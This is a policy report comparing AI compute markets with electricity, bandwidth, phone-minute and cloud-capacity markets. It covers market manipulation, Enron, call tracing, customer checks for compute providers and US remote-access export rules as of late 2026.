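California's electricity market looked liquid before its crisis. From 1998, the state's three big private utilities, which served about 78% of demand, had to buy power through a new Power Exchange with a public price for every hour. Large volumes traded every day, mainly because the state required it. The utilities had little freedom to sign long-term contracts, and the state had frozen most of their retail prices.

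The state's wholesale power costs then rose from about $7.4 billion in 1999 to $27 billion in 2000. In December 2000 the average price on the Power Exchange was more than ten times what it had been a year earlier. The largest utility, PG&E, was buying power for far more than it could charge its customers, and it filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. Rolling blackouts hit the state that winter and spring.

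Each of the main independent generating companies owned less than a tenth of California's capacity, but in a shortage that was enough to raise prices. Suppose a company has 1,000 MW running and the price is $100 per MWh. If it shuts down 100 MW, the grid operator has to call on a plant that costs $150 per MWh to run, and every generator receives the new price. The company's hourly revenue rises from $100,000 to $135,000, and it burns less fuel. This works only when few other plants are available and customers don't cut their use, as in California on hot days.

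Economists disagreed about how much of the increase came from such behaviour. In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) compared actual prices with the estimated cost of the last plant needed to meet demand. Spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000, and they attributed 59% of the rise, about $4.1 billion, to market power. The rest came from higher production costs and from the extra profits that cheap plants earn whenever supply is tight.

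Scott Harvey and William Hogan replied that such estimates depend on simplified models, which can make a plant's real operating limits look like deliberate withholding. There was certainly a shortage. A dry year had cut hydroelectric output in the Northwest, gas and pollution permits had become expensive, and companies had built few new plants. Federal investigators concluded in 2003 that the shortage and the flawed market design were the root causes and that manipulation had made the crisis worse. Their conclusion seems the most reasonable, since withholding is most profitable when supplies are already short.

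Two of the abuses have close parallels in compute. Enron bought power in California, sent it to a partner outside the state and brought it back. Using this intermediary made the local power look imported, so it escaped the state's price cap. Gas traders also reported false prices to the publishers of gas indices, which could raise electricity prices too because gas plants often set the price of power.

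In June 2001, FERC limited prices across the West, and California signed long contracts worth around $40 billion. Prices fell, but cheaper gas and lower consumption also helped, so it is hard to say how much the limits contributed. The contracts stopped the panic but left customers paying high prices for years.

A company that rents GPUs by the hour and sells AI services at a fixed monthly fee is in much the same position as PG&E was. A busy spot market does not protect it. A low average market share among providers would not be reassuring either, because in a shortage like that of March 2026, the providers that still had chips available could have considerable power over the price.

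### How regulators keep sight of traded power

Power regulators use several kinds of record, and each one misses something.

| Record | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company and its owners or affiliates | What the company trades |
| FERC's quarterly reports | Seller, buyer, price, quantity, place and dates | What the power is for; recent trades |
| Reports under the EU's REMIT regulation | Orders and trades, the parties and whoever benefits | The physical path; what the power is for |
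| Electronic tags | Source, path, destination and amount per hour | Price; transfers inside one grid area |

A US company that wants to sell wholesale power at market prices first needs FERC's permission. It has to disclose its affiliates and show that it and its affiliates together lack market power or have mitigated it. FERC can withdraw the permission.

Since 2002, sellers have also had to file quarterly reports on their contracts and sales. The reports are public, so rivals and researchers can search them, not just FERC staff. They list each sale separately, and a later amendment requires sellers to state whether they report their trades to an index publisher. However, a January sale may not appear until the end of April, which is too late to intervene. For sales through an operator such as PJM, the reports list the operator as the buyer, so they don't show whose customers used the power.

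REMIT, which the EU adopted in 2011, is faster and broader. A trader registers with a national regulator, names whoever ultimately controls it and receives a code that goes on every report. It must report orders and trades in standard contracts, including derivatives, by the next working day. It must also publish inside information, such as a plant breakdown, before trading on it. REMIT also covers supply contracts with consumers of at least 600 gigawatt-hours a year, which a data centre drawing 69 MW around the clock would reach. Europe's energy regulators may therefore already have a record of who supplies a large AI cluster with power, though not of who rents the chips.

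Electronic tags are the closest thing the electricity market has to shipment tracking. Before electricity moves from one grid area to another, a trader submits a tag that names the generating source, each area and transmission contract on the way, the destination, and the megawatts for every hour. The operators along the path have to approve it. Tags exist to keep the grid stable, but they also help investigators. Both legs of an export-and-return trade like Enron's cross a border between grid areas, so both need a tag. Since 2012, FERC has required that its staff have access to the tags.

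A tag shows the path the parties scheduled, but the electricity itself spreads over many lines. The tag also lists no price, so an investigator has to match it with a sales report to find out who profited. More importantly, none of the four records shows what a customer does with the power. FERC mostly doesn't need to know, because the harms it polices are unfair prices and unreliable supply. A compute regulator worried about a dangerous training run would need to know what customers do with the compute.

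### How well compute fits

| What helped power trade | Compute in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A unit that does not change | An H100-hour keeps its name but loses value as new chips arrive |
| A duty to serve rivals | None |
| A central operator | None across companies |
| Auctions that most of the market uses | Small marketplaces; most deals are private |
| Prices that reflect location | Separate prices by chip, with few by place or network |
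| Ability to reach distant customers | Better than power for work that can tolerate delay |

Compute and power are most alike in their timing. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, notes that an unused chip-hour is lost for good, like an unused hour at a power plant, and that much of the work can wait. On one public marketplace, the busiest hour of the day had 2.6 times the traffic of the quietest. A provider with enough chips for that peak would use 69% of them on average. A power market would let the price fall at night, but AI providers mostly sell delayed service at a fixed discount, typically half price. In Zhu's simulation of a week on 512 chips, prices that responded to spare capacity, together with better allocation of the chips, raised profit by 7.4%. This gain is useful but modest, and the simulation gave one provider full control of its own prices.

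Computing work can also move in a way that power can't. Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou (2026), in *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap*, simulated 11 data centres in Texas whose operators shifted jobs towards cheap electricity. The operators cut their power bills by 7% to 21% at summer prices and 11% to 29% at winter prices. But they crowded into the same cheap hours and sites, and their combined peak demand rose by 29% in summer. Delaying jobs reduced grid congestion by 33.5%, and moving them between sites reduced it by 15.5%. Doing both left congestion unchanged because new bottlenecks replaced the old ones.

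These savings are probably too small to make many customers move. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, an H100 machine draws roughly 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At $50 per MWh, that power costs about 6 cents an hour, compared with an hourly rent of $2.74 in October. Even a gap of $200 per MWh between two places would change the hourly cost by only 25 cents. The rent comes to about $2,200 for each MWh used. *The Compute Heat Rate*, a self-published estimate by Royal, puts the most an AI data centre could rationally pay for power at about $3,270 per MWh. Billimoria and Byers (2026), in *Bits-to-Watts*, also infer the value of power from cloud prices and find that it varies widely by region, time and reliability. Power futures would therefore be a poor hedge for GPU rents.

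There are also limits on moving compute jobs. Pan and colleagues let jobs move only between sites with the same operator. A training run on thousands of linked chips has to move as a whole to another cluster of similar size, and data laws may forbid the move. When an operator does move a job, the only record may be in its own scheduling software, whereas an equivalent transfer of power between grid areas would need a tag.

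Several researchers have tried to give compute the kind of price that PJM calculates. In *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute*, Pyltsov and Zeng (2026) built a small model that clears electricity and AI requests together, with three data centres on a standard 30-point test grid. The model splits the price of a request into parts, including energy, grid congestion and GPU scarcity, so a customer could see why it rose. At the busiest hour in normal conditions, a million tokens of conversation cost $0.007, almost all of it for energy. When 60% of the chips at one site failed, the price in the neighbouring region rose to $0.40.

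Compute can't simply copy power pricing, because the normal price covers electricity but not the chips, which cost far more. Pyltsov and Zeng say owners would have to recover their investment separately. Power has a milder form of this problem. State regulators doubted that PJM's energy prices would pay for enough new plants, so PJM also runs a market that pays generators to commit years ahead to being available. Long reservations do a similar job for compute, which is a good reason to expect them to survive. In *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets*, BCG likewise expects some AI prices to behave more like long utility contracts than like wholesale power.

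Central clearing does exist on a smaller scale. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes a system in which teams bid for AI training resources. Each group of teams has its own price, which depends on how much capacity the group already owns and how much it buys from a shared supply. This works because one organisation can set the rules and count the machines. China may try something broader, as Li and colleagues report that its planners have named the joint dispatch of compute and electricity as a policy direction, but that is still far from a working operator.

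Elsewhere, a central operator for compute seems unlikely, because there is no physical need for one. A surge in demand on one company's cluster doesn't overload a competitor's, so rival clouds can run without coordinating. The reference price for compute will probably have to come from reported deals, which are easier to distort than the results of an auction that most of the market has to use.

The missing duty to serve rivals is harder to judge. Forward Market Design's *The Race to Build Compute Markets* describes hyperscalers as owning the hardware, running it and selling directly to users, much as the old utilities did. But FERC opened the power lines because competitors had no other way to reach customers, whereas AI developers can choose among dozens of clouds or buy their own chips. The case for open access is therefore weaker in compute, except perhaps for the largest linked clusters,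 which few companies can supply. Order 888 requires the owner of a line to serve everyone on equal terms. A similar rule for compute would need a broad security exception, because customer checks are useful only if cluster owners can refuse customers.

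## Comparing compute with telecom bandwidth and earlier exchanges for computer time

Telecom capacity and computer time resemble compute more closely than electricity does. Private firms own the equipment, rival sellers can run it without a central operator, and new technology keeps making older equipment less valuable. Investors have tried to create commodity markets in bandwidth and computer time, and most of those attempts failed. Salmon argues for a compute market by pointing to two fair examples of success: oil, where futures brought in money for exploration after 1983, and radio spectrum, which governments began to auction in the 1990s.

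### A standard circuit from New York to Los Angeles

Bandwidth is the rate at which a line can carry data. *Enron Opens Bandwidth Commodity Trading Service* (Ginty, 1999) describes the energy trader Enron's first bandwidth trade, announced in December 1999. The network company Global Crossing sold a DS-3, a standard circuit carrying 45 megabits per second, between New York and Los Angeles. Enron's president, Jeff Skilling, compared existing telecom contracts to the inflexible contracts for oil in the 1970s and for electric power before 1994.

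Buying a circuit was slow. An executive at RateXchange, a bandwidth exchange in San Francisco, said deals usually took 90 days and had a 90% failure rate, according to RCR Wireless' *Online bandwidth exchange expected to come to fruition in February*. RateXchange was selling a solution to these problems, so it had reason to exaggerate them.

The remedy was a standard contract with delivery at pooling points, buildings where many carriers' networks meet. A trade was supposed to work like this:

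1. The seller and the buyer each connect their networks to the pooling points at both ends of a route.
2. They agree on a price and a start date for a standard circuit.
3. The pooling-point operator switches the buyer's connection onto the seller's circuit, in principle at once.
4. When the contract ends, the operator disconnects the buyer, and the seller can sell the circuit again.

LighTrade, which ran pooling points, planned to charge a fixed fee for each port and another for making the connection. RateXchange put its hubs in buildings in New York, Los Angeles and London where carriers already connected their networks. It offered contracts for the next few months and year-long forwards starting each quarter, according to Channel Futures' *Bandwidth Markets Take Off*. Its London rival, Band-X, also posted offers.

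*Bandwidth Trading in the Real World* (Cheliotis 2000), a study by an IBM researcher, covers all 473 offers on the two sites on 18 December 1999. About 60% were for a DS-3 or the next common size up, 155 megabits per second, so sellers had largely settled on a unit. But most offers required a commitment of at least a year, few stated the quality of the service, and prices for the same route often differed by thousands of dollars a month.

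The cheapest direct DS-3 from New York to Los Angeles cost $30,200 a month, and the average offer was about $36,000. Connecting through Denver with two circuits cost at least $31,900, but the average was about $35,000. The direct route was cheaper for a customer who needed one connection, but a customer who needed several might have paid less by going through Denver. In a liquid market, the offers would have been much closer together.

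### What Enron claimed and what changed hands

Enron reported 321 bandwidth trades with 45 counterparties in its annual report for 2000. The number of trades rose from 3 in the first quarter to 236 in the fourth, but the year's total was small compared with the 548,000 deals that Enron's trading website handled that year across all products.

In an internal list of goals, Enron (2000) put the year's volume at 5,700 DS-3 months, equivalent to 475 circuits for a year. At the cheapest New York–Los Angeles price from December 1999, this capacity would have been worth about $172 million. The true value was probably lower because prices were falling and many routes were shorter.

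Enron also reported in its annual report that it delivered more than 72,000 terabytes of network services. A DS-3 running at full speed for a month carries about 14.8 terabytes, so 5,700 of them could carry about 84,000 terabytes. If both figures cover roughly the same deals, customers would have had to keep their circuits 85% full day and night. Enron was more likely counting the capacity it sold, whether or not anybody sent data over it.

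Forecasts were much larger than any of these volumes. Enron told shareholders that the broadband market would grow from $17 billion to $1.4 trillion within five years. The research firm Ovum expected traders to swap $20 billion of contracts a year by 2006, according to eWeek's *Bandwidth Traders Gleeful Amid Gloom* (2001). The two forecasts measure slightly different things, but the 70-fold gap between them suggests that neither had much evidence behind it.

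Bandwidth trading seemed to be growing quickly in 2001. In April, an Enron executive told eWeek that the company had done more than twice as much business in three months as in all of 2000. eWeek's *Wall St. Trades Bandwidth* (2001) reported that Morgan Stanley and Cantor Fitzgerald had entered the market by August. But Enron's broadband unit lost $102 million in one quarter that year, according to Light Reading's *Enron's Empty Bandwidth* (2001), and Enron filed for bankruptcy in December. Long's *Energy Merchants Cease Bandwidth Trading* (2002) reported that the other regular traders had agreed in autumn 2001 to settle all their forward contracts in cash, even though many called for delivery in 2002 and 2003.

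Few of the trades seem to have involved firms that needed bandwidth. A RateXchange executive told Groom, a Reuters reporter, that the energy companies had mostly been trading with each other. Stephan Beckert of the research firm Telegeography told Hayward, in *Trading places*, that Telegeography never found a carrier that had bought a circuit from Enron or traded one with it. His account can't be complete, since Global Crossing publicly sold Enron the first circuit, but it is consistent with the RateXchange executive's. Auctions aimed at real users also did badly. *Going Once, Going Twice* (Henderson, 2000) reports that RateXchange offered European bandwidth worth more than $40 million in five auctions in June 2000, and only one ended in a sale.

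### Fraud, glut and the nature of bandwidth

Some of the causes were specific to Enron. Trading bandwidth requires a way to measure and control the amount and quality of the capacity sold, and Enron said it had software that did this. The SEC, the US securities regulator, sued seven former broadband executives and employees. Its *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the software did not work as claimed. It also alleges that Enron's broadband unit had no recurring revenue in 2000 and made almost all its income from one-off sales and swaps. Stan Hanks, the unit's former technology chief, still thinks bandwidth trading could have worked. He told Moss in *The unmaking of Enron Broadband* that Enron moved in 200 people from its energy business before the market was ready.

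A glut of fibre also did great damage. Industry experts told Groom that US carriers were using about 10% of their fibre capacity, or less. Prices had fallen for years and everybody expected them to keep falling, so buyers had no reason to lock in a price. Overbuilding was partly to blame, but new equipment could also multiply the capacity of fibre already in the ground, so prices would have fallen somewhat even without the investment bubble.

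Other causes lay in bandwidth itself. A circuit from New York to Los Angeles is no use to somebody who needs one to Miami, and only a few companies own lines on any route. Tom Madaras, who had worked on capacity trading at Enron, said in Capacity's *Is bandwidth a tradable commodity?* (2013) that these owners didn't want liquidity or visible prices, because customers could then switch easily to the cheapest seller. *Bandwidth trading no longer a case of 'if' but 'when,' says report* (Fuller, 2001) makes the same point about producers in general, whose brands are worth nothing in a commodity market.

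Delivery was another obstacle. Capacity between cities was plentiful, but connections within them were often congested, and too few pooling points linked the networks. Reliant, another energy company, told Long that carriers were also reluctant to sign firm contracts, under which a seller pays damages if it fails to deliver. They preferred to promise only their best efforts, which a trader who has resold a circuit can't rely on.

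The timing helps separate these causes. Reliant was already cutting back in late October 2001, before Enron went bankrupt. In 2004, well after Enron's collapse, the New York exchange Arbinet opened a market for internet connections. An Arbinet executive told Hayward that internet providers turned out not to be equal, and that customers lost interest in bidding once they had found a supplier they liked. Epsilon, a network company, tried again in 2012 with 60 connection sites around the world, but Madaras still thought too few companies controlled each route. Enron's fraud and bankruptcy explain why trading stopped so suddenly. An honest company would probably have built a small market, though not the one Enron and Ovum forecast.

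### Why phone minutes traded well

Arbinet did much better with phone calls. Phone companies constantly need other companies to complete calls to places their own networks don't reach, and they pay by the minute. Arbinet's members connected their networks to its switches. Sellers set a price for each destination, and Arbinet routed each call to a seller, collected from the buyer, paid the seller and kept a fee.

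eWeek's *Telecom Trades* estimated that Arbinet early on handled about 2 billion minutes a year, or roughly 1% of the minutes carriers sold. According to Arbinet's *Form 10-K* for 2007, volume grew from 11.9 billion minutes in 2005 to 14.4 billion in 2007, while membership rose from 399 to 990. Volume then fell to 13.2 billion in 2008. These minutes were calls that people made, so they are better evidence of a market than Enron's trades.

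Minutes had several advantages over circuits. The connection points and routes already existed. A buyer could tell within seconds whether a call had gone through and, if a seller's line was bad, send the next call elsewhere, while a customer with a bad circuit might be stuck with it for a year. Prices also differed enough between sellers to make shopping around worthwhile. In Channel Futures' *Band-X Now Has Minutes to Trade in U.S. Market*, a Band-X executive described the business as an arbitrage market.

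Wholesale calling became a large physical market with hardly any derivatives, the opposite of what the big exchanges are planning for compute. The head of Nytex, a later exchange for phone minutes, told Hayward that customers bought minutes for immediate use and did not hedge three months ahead.

Arbinet appealed to carriers partly because it was anonymous, so they could sell spare capacity cheaply without their retail customers finding out. Many members later asked to know whom they were dealing with, at least for some of their calls.

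### How chains of carriers hid illegal calls

Calls within the United States also pass through chains of companies. Suppose a small internet phone company has to deliver calls to customers of a large carrier in Ohio through intermediaries A, B and C. The company pays A 0.30 cents a minute, A pays B 0.25 cents, B pays C 0.20 cents, and C hands the calls to the carrier. These prices are invented, but real margins are also a tiny fraction of a dollar.

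The carrier knows C, and C knows B, but only A, the first company, has dealt with the caller. The number on the recipient's screen is weak evidence of who is calling because internet calling software can display any number. If a fraudster places 10 million one-minute calls, A earns $5,000, which wouldn't pay for much of an investigation. If A refuses the calls, a competitor will probably take them.

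Congress responded with the TRACED Act of 2019. Under that law and its other powers, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, introduced four main measures:

| Measure | How it works | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Caller authentication | The first provider signs the call digitally and grades what it knows: A for the customer and the right to use the number, B for the customer only, C for neither | Older equipment drops the signature, and a careless provider can sign anything |
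| Call traceback | The last provider names the company that handed it the call, which names the one before, and so on | It starts after the call and may end at a foreign company that doesn't answer |
| Provider registry | Providers file their plans for preventing illegal calls, and others must refuse calls from any provider not listed | Filing an empty plan costs little |
| Duty to know the upstream provider | Each provider must take reasonable steps to make sure that the company handing it calls isn't sending large numbers of illegal ones | It reaches only one step back |

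An industry group run by the trade association USTelecom carries out the tracebacks. Since 2024, every provider has had to answer a request within 24 hours. A chain of five companies could take five days if each took the full 24 hours, which is fast enough to stop a campaign that lasts for months but not one aimed at an election the next day.

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice that urged them not to vote. The caller ID showed somebody else's number, but the provider, Lingo Telecom, had relied on its customer's word and given the calls the top authentication grade, A. This made the calls look more trustworthy than they were. Traceback still found the source, and state investigators publicly named Lingo and the customer about two weeks later. Lingo paid $1 million to settle with the FCC.

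The best result came after the FCC told phone companies in July 2022 to stop carrying traffic from one group, which had made more than 5 billion calls about car warranties in three months of 2021. The FCC later reported that these calls had fallen by 99%.

The registry was much weaker at first because the FCC accepted most filings without checking them. One company uploaded a Windows printer test page instead of a plan. In December 2024 the FCC warned more than 2,400 providers about faulty filings, and in August 2025 it removed over 1,200 from the registry. Removal is a severe penalty because other providers must then refuse the company's calls, but the FCC made these removals more than four years after the registry opened.

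The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received 58.5 billion automated calls in 2019 and just under 53 billion in 2024, a fall of about 10%. These totals include legal calls such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, which suggests that the worst calls declined more than the total did. Other changes, such as better call-blocking apps, may also have helped.

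Tracing calls and then cutting off the provider seems to have worked better than asking providers to vouch for their own customers. Compute resellers would have similar reasons not to look closely at their buyers, although they make far fewer and larger sales.

### Auctioning time on one computer

The idea of trading computer time is almost as old as sharing a computer. Ivan Sutherland's *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968) describes an auction for time on a computer at Harvard. Users bid for future slots in a made-up currency called yen, and people with more important projects received more of it. A bid tied up a user's yen only until the slot had passed, so nobody ran out towards the end of the month. Sutherland reported that the machine was in use nearly 100% of the time. A survey that CommerceNet mentions traces the idea of using markets to allocate computing resources back to this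 auction.

Despite the paper's title, the scheme was a reservation system, closer to today's internal markets for AI training capacity than to CME Group's planned futures. A single owner controlled the machine, issued the currency and decided who got more of it. Because there was only one computer, users didn't have to agree on a standard unit.

### Why Amazon gave up open bidding

Amazon began selling spare cloud capacity as "spot instances" in December 2009. Customers set the most they would pay per hour. Those whose limit was at or above the current spot price got a machine and paid that price. If the spot price later rose above a customer's limit, Amazon shut down that customer's machine.

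From outside this looked like an auction, but Amazon could set a hidden minimum price. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues at the Technion in Israel studied the price history in 2011 and concluded that most prices probably came from a randomly changing minimum, not from competition between customers. Those prices would therefore have been a misleading measure of demand for computing.

Open bidding also produced sudden price jumps. Suppose a machine normally costs $1 an hour, and customers bid $10 to avoid having their work interrupted, expecting to pay about $1. If spare capacity runs short and two of these customers compete for the last machine, the price can jump to $10. In late 2017 Amazon stopped requiring bids and began changing prices gradually, in line with longer-term supply and demand. It still took machines back when it needed them, but customers could no longer reduce the risk of interruption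 by bidding more.

Spot instances survived because they are useful to both the seller and its customers. But they are one seller's discount scheme, and customers can't resell the machines as they could a commodity.

Amazon did allow resale of another product, opening a marketplace in 2012 where customers could sell the remaining months of a reservation to other Amazon customers. The seller chose the price and Amazon took a fee. Because both parties had Amazon accounts, resale didn't hide the new user from Amazon. The disadvantage was that the reservation could be used only at Amazon.

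### Two exchanges for ordinary cloud computing

Deutsche Börse, the German exchange company, and the software firm Zimory tried to create a market for computing capacity from many cloud providers. Markets Media's *Deutsche Börse Launches Venue for Trading Excess IT Capacity* describes how the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange would set standards for the product, admitting participants, changing providers and guaranteed capacity. Buyers could choose the provider and the country whose laws would apply to their data. Providers could also trade with each other, for example to serve a customer somewhere they had no data centre.

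The exchange opened in 2014 and closed in 2016. Its chief executive, Randolf Roth, says in The Economist's *How to turn compute into a financial asset* (2026) that it closed because ordinary processors were too difficult to standardise and connecting different clouds to the exchange cost too much. The futures and options that people had hoped for never followed.

In April 2014, CME Group announced a similar plan for an exchange with 6fusion, which had patented a unit called the Workload Allocation Cube (CME Group, 2014). The unit combined processing, storage and networking into a single measure, and 6fusion's software would track the delivery of capacity. The partners expected to start testing that year, but twelve years later CME had not yet listed a compute future.

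Few customers want exactly the mixture in a single combined unit, which is also a problem with the weighted averages proposed for AI chips. Ordinary cloud customers also had little need for a hedge, because prices were falling. Amazon had announced its 42nd price cut a few weeks before the CME plan. Anyone with a credit card could already rent a machine within minutes, so an exchange would have had to offer something better than that.

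CME now plans to offer one contract per chip and settle it in cash, reversing both main choices from 2014. It no longer has to combine different kinds of resources or connect rival clouds, but it now depends on an index of deals made by others.

### Signs that a market is failing

These cases suggest eight warning signs:

| Sign | Earlier case | Compute in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The largest owners stay out | Carriers in bandwidth | Yes, most large deals are private |
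| Publicity runs far ahead of reported trades | Enron's forecasts | Yes |
| The unit leaves out something buyers pay for | 6fusion; Arbinet's internet exchange | Partly, since it can work for single machines but not for large clusters |
| Few sellers can supply the same item | Long-distance circuits | Partly, for large linked clusters |
| Delivery needs special connections | Bandwidth; Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange | Partly, since a single machine takes minutes but a cluster takes planning |
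| Traders deal mainly with each other | Energy companies in bandwidth | Too early to tell, as CME's futures have not started |
| Prices fall so steadily that nobody hedges | Bandwidth; ordinary cloud computing | No |
| One firm holds the market together | Enron; Amazon's spot instances | No |

Compute clearly shows two of the eight signs: large owners stay out of the market, and publicity runs ahead of trading. It partly shows three more. The absence of large owners matters more than the publicity, which does no harm if trading eventually catches up. If large owners stay out for good, the open market will remain a place to sell surplus capacity.

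Once compute futures begin trading, regulators should watch for traders dealing mainly with each other. They could ask exchanges each month what share of open contracts belongs to companies that own or rent chips. A low share would be normal at first, since trading firms often start a market. If the share were still low after a year or two while volume kept rising, the market would look much like the bandwidth market in early 2001.

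### Are scarce chips and standard models enough?

People who expect compute to succeed can point to two large differences. Bandwidth traders had far too much fibre to sell, whereas AI developers have struggled to find enough chips. Apollo's *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026) reported in June that GPUs were scarce, memory prices were surging and TSMC's capacity had effectively sold out. Apollo is an investment firm, but the sold-out H100s of early 2026 support its account. The second difference is that a few Nvidia models dominate AI computing, so an exchange doesn't have to standardise the wide variety of processors that Roth failed to standardise.

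The market is also much larger, and many more companies now have a reason to care about the price of compute. The Economist cites an estimate that businesses spent $129 billion on cloud services in the first quarter of 2026, more than they spent in a whole year a decade earlier.

Scarcity is the weaker of the two arguments, partly because it can disappear quickly. Rents for several newer chips had fallen by late November. In April 2001, a bandwidth trader at Williams Communications told eWeek that the company saw no oversupply. By the following January, trading had collapsed amid a glut. Scarcity also doesn't necessarily help an exchange, because providers that can sell everything through private contracts don't need one.

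Sharp moves in GPU rents, both up and down, help compute trading more, because customers can't simply wait for lower prices as bandwidth buyers could. Buyers and sellers therefore both have a reason to hedge, which was never true of bandwidth. This would remain the case even if the present surplus lasted for a while, as long as people couldn't be sure that it would.

The dominance of a few chips makes it easier to trade compute on single machines. But telecom bandwidth also had a standard unit, the DS-3, which ran at the same speed from every seller, and it traded poorly because customers needed a particular route with reliable connections at both ends. Large training runs have a similar requirement, because they depend on the network between the chips as well as the chips themselves.

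Phone minutes may be the closest precedent for smaller compute rentals. GPU-hours on single machines are quick to deliver, and buyers can test them cheaply and switch sellers for the next rental. Resale could therefore spread through chains of small companies even if compute futures fail, and regulators who watched only the futures market would miss it.

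## Identifying the real customer when capacity is resold

When GPU-hours are resold through several small companies, the company that owns the chips may never deal with the one using them. Banks have faced a similar problem for decades, and proposals for compute borrow their solution, the know-your-customer (KYC) check. Egan and Heim (2023) adapted it for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. At the time, the United States did not require these companies to verify who their customers were.

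### The steps of a customer check

Under Egan and Heim's design, a cloud company would do the following:

1. Verify the customer's identity from its proof of incorporation, registered address, list of directors and tax number, and compare these with government registers.
2. Find the people behind the customer. This means anyone who exercises substantial control or who directly or indirectly holds at least 25%. Somebody who owns half of a holding company that owns 60% of the customer has an indirect share of 30%, so the provider would record that person's name, nationality, home address and date of birth.
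3. Screen these names against the US sanctions list and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US exporters may not supply without a licence. Unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern would also count as warning signs.
4. Ask what the compute is for and, where relevant, who will sublet it.
5. Apply the full checks only above a set amount of total compute, at first roughly what it took to train GPT-4.
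6. Monitor usage, with warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of that amount.
7. Keep records of whom it accepted and refused.
8. Report high-risk customers to the government, which could order it to cut them off.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) separates monitoring into three tasks: verifying identity, classifying workloads (for example, telling training from inference) and accounting for the compute used. Good identity documents help only with the first.

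Classifying workloads is much harder. Egan and Heim admit that a provider can collect a customer's statement of purpose but may struggle to verify it, and some cloud services are built so that the provider can't see the customer's data. They would rely on what the provider knows from the order and the bill, such as the number of chips, how the network links them and how long they run. A provider would then have reason to question a customer who says it is serving a chatbot but orders thousands of tightly linked chips.

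The warnings also give providers less time to check large customers. Suppose the full checks apply once a customer has used 5 million GPU-hours. A customer running 1,000 chips triggers the 50% warning after 104 days and reaches the limit 104 days later. If the customer runs 10,000 chips, the provider has only about 10 days between the warning and the limit.

Egan and Heim expected this to matter little in practice. GPUs were scarce, so customers had to request thousands of them well in advance, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually went through a sales team. They also expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it from the start. The design therefore works best in an illiquid market. If a marketplace could supply a thousand linked chips in minutes, it would remove the negotiation in which the check happens. Large linked clusters are still traded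 through private deals in late 2026, so checks on the biggest customers should survive for now, but checks on medium-sized orders are more at risk.

The banks' experience suggests that rules are harder to enforce than to write. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but it also made customers more evasive. Shell companies remained a problem. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of company owners would help from 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it.

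### What the law requires in December 2026

For years, US export law treated renting a chip differently from buying one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules. It repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent one abroad.

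| Measure | Effect on rented compute | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | US cloud companies would verify foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same | Proposed, apparently never made final |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips | Never enforced, formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
| BIS remote-access rule, November 2026 | Data centres abroad need a licence to supply large amounts of compute to companies from China and certain other countries | In force, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |
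| Remote Access Security Act | BIS could regulate remote access directly | Passed by the House, waiting in the Senate |
| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Cloud companies could report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced in the House |

The 2024 proposal came closest to a general KYC duty. It grew out of a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks, and it would also have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who were training large AI models with dangerous cyber abilities. The reporting requirement rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. US cloud companies still have to avoid customers on the sanctions list, which requires some screening of names but much less than the eight steps above.

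The strongest rule in force is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS will decide applications case by case.

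Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At October's price of $2.74 an hour per chip, renting 760 H100s costs about $1.5 million a month. The limit applies to the capacity available at one time, unlike Egan and Heim's threshold, which was an accumulated total that even a small customer can eventually reach.

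The rule covers indirect as well as direct access. If a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived, the rule still applies, and the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. "Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an operator can't protect itself simply by not asking.

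The rule still leaves gaps. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so a data centre inside the United States can apparently go on renting to a Chinese company that is not under sanctions. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. An operator relying on this exemption would need to know what its customer is running, which is what billing records show least well. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already changed how the agency reviews licence applications. Licences can also carry conditions for a particular data centre, but these don't bind the licence holder's competitors.

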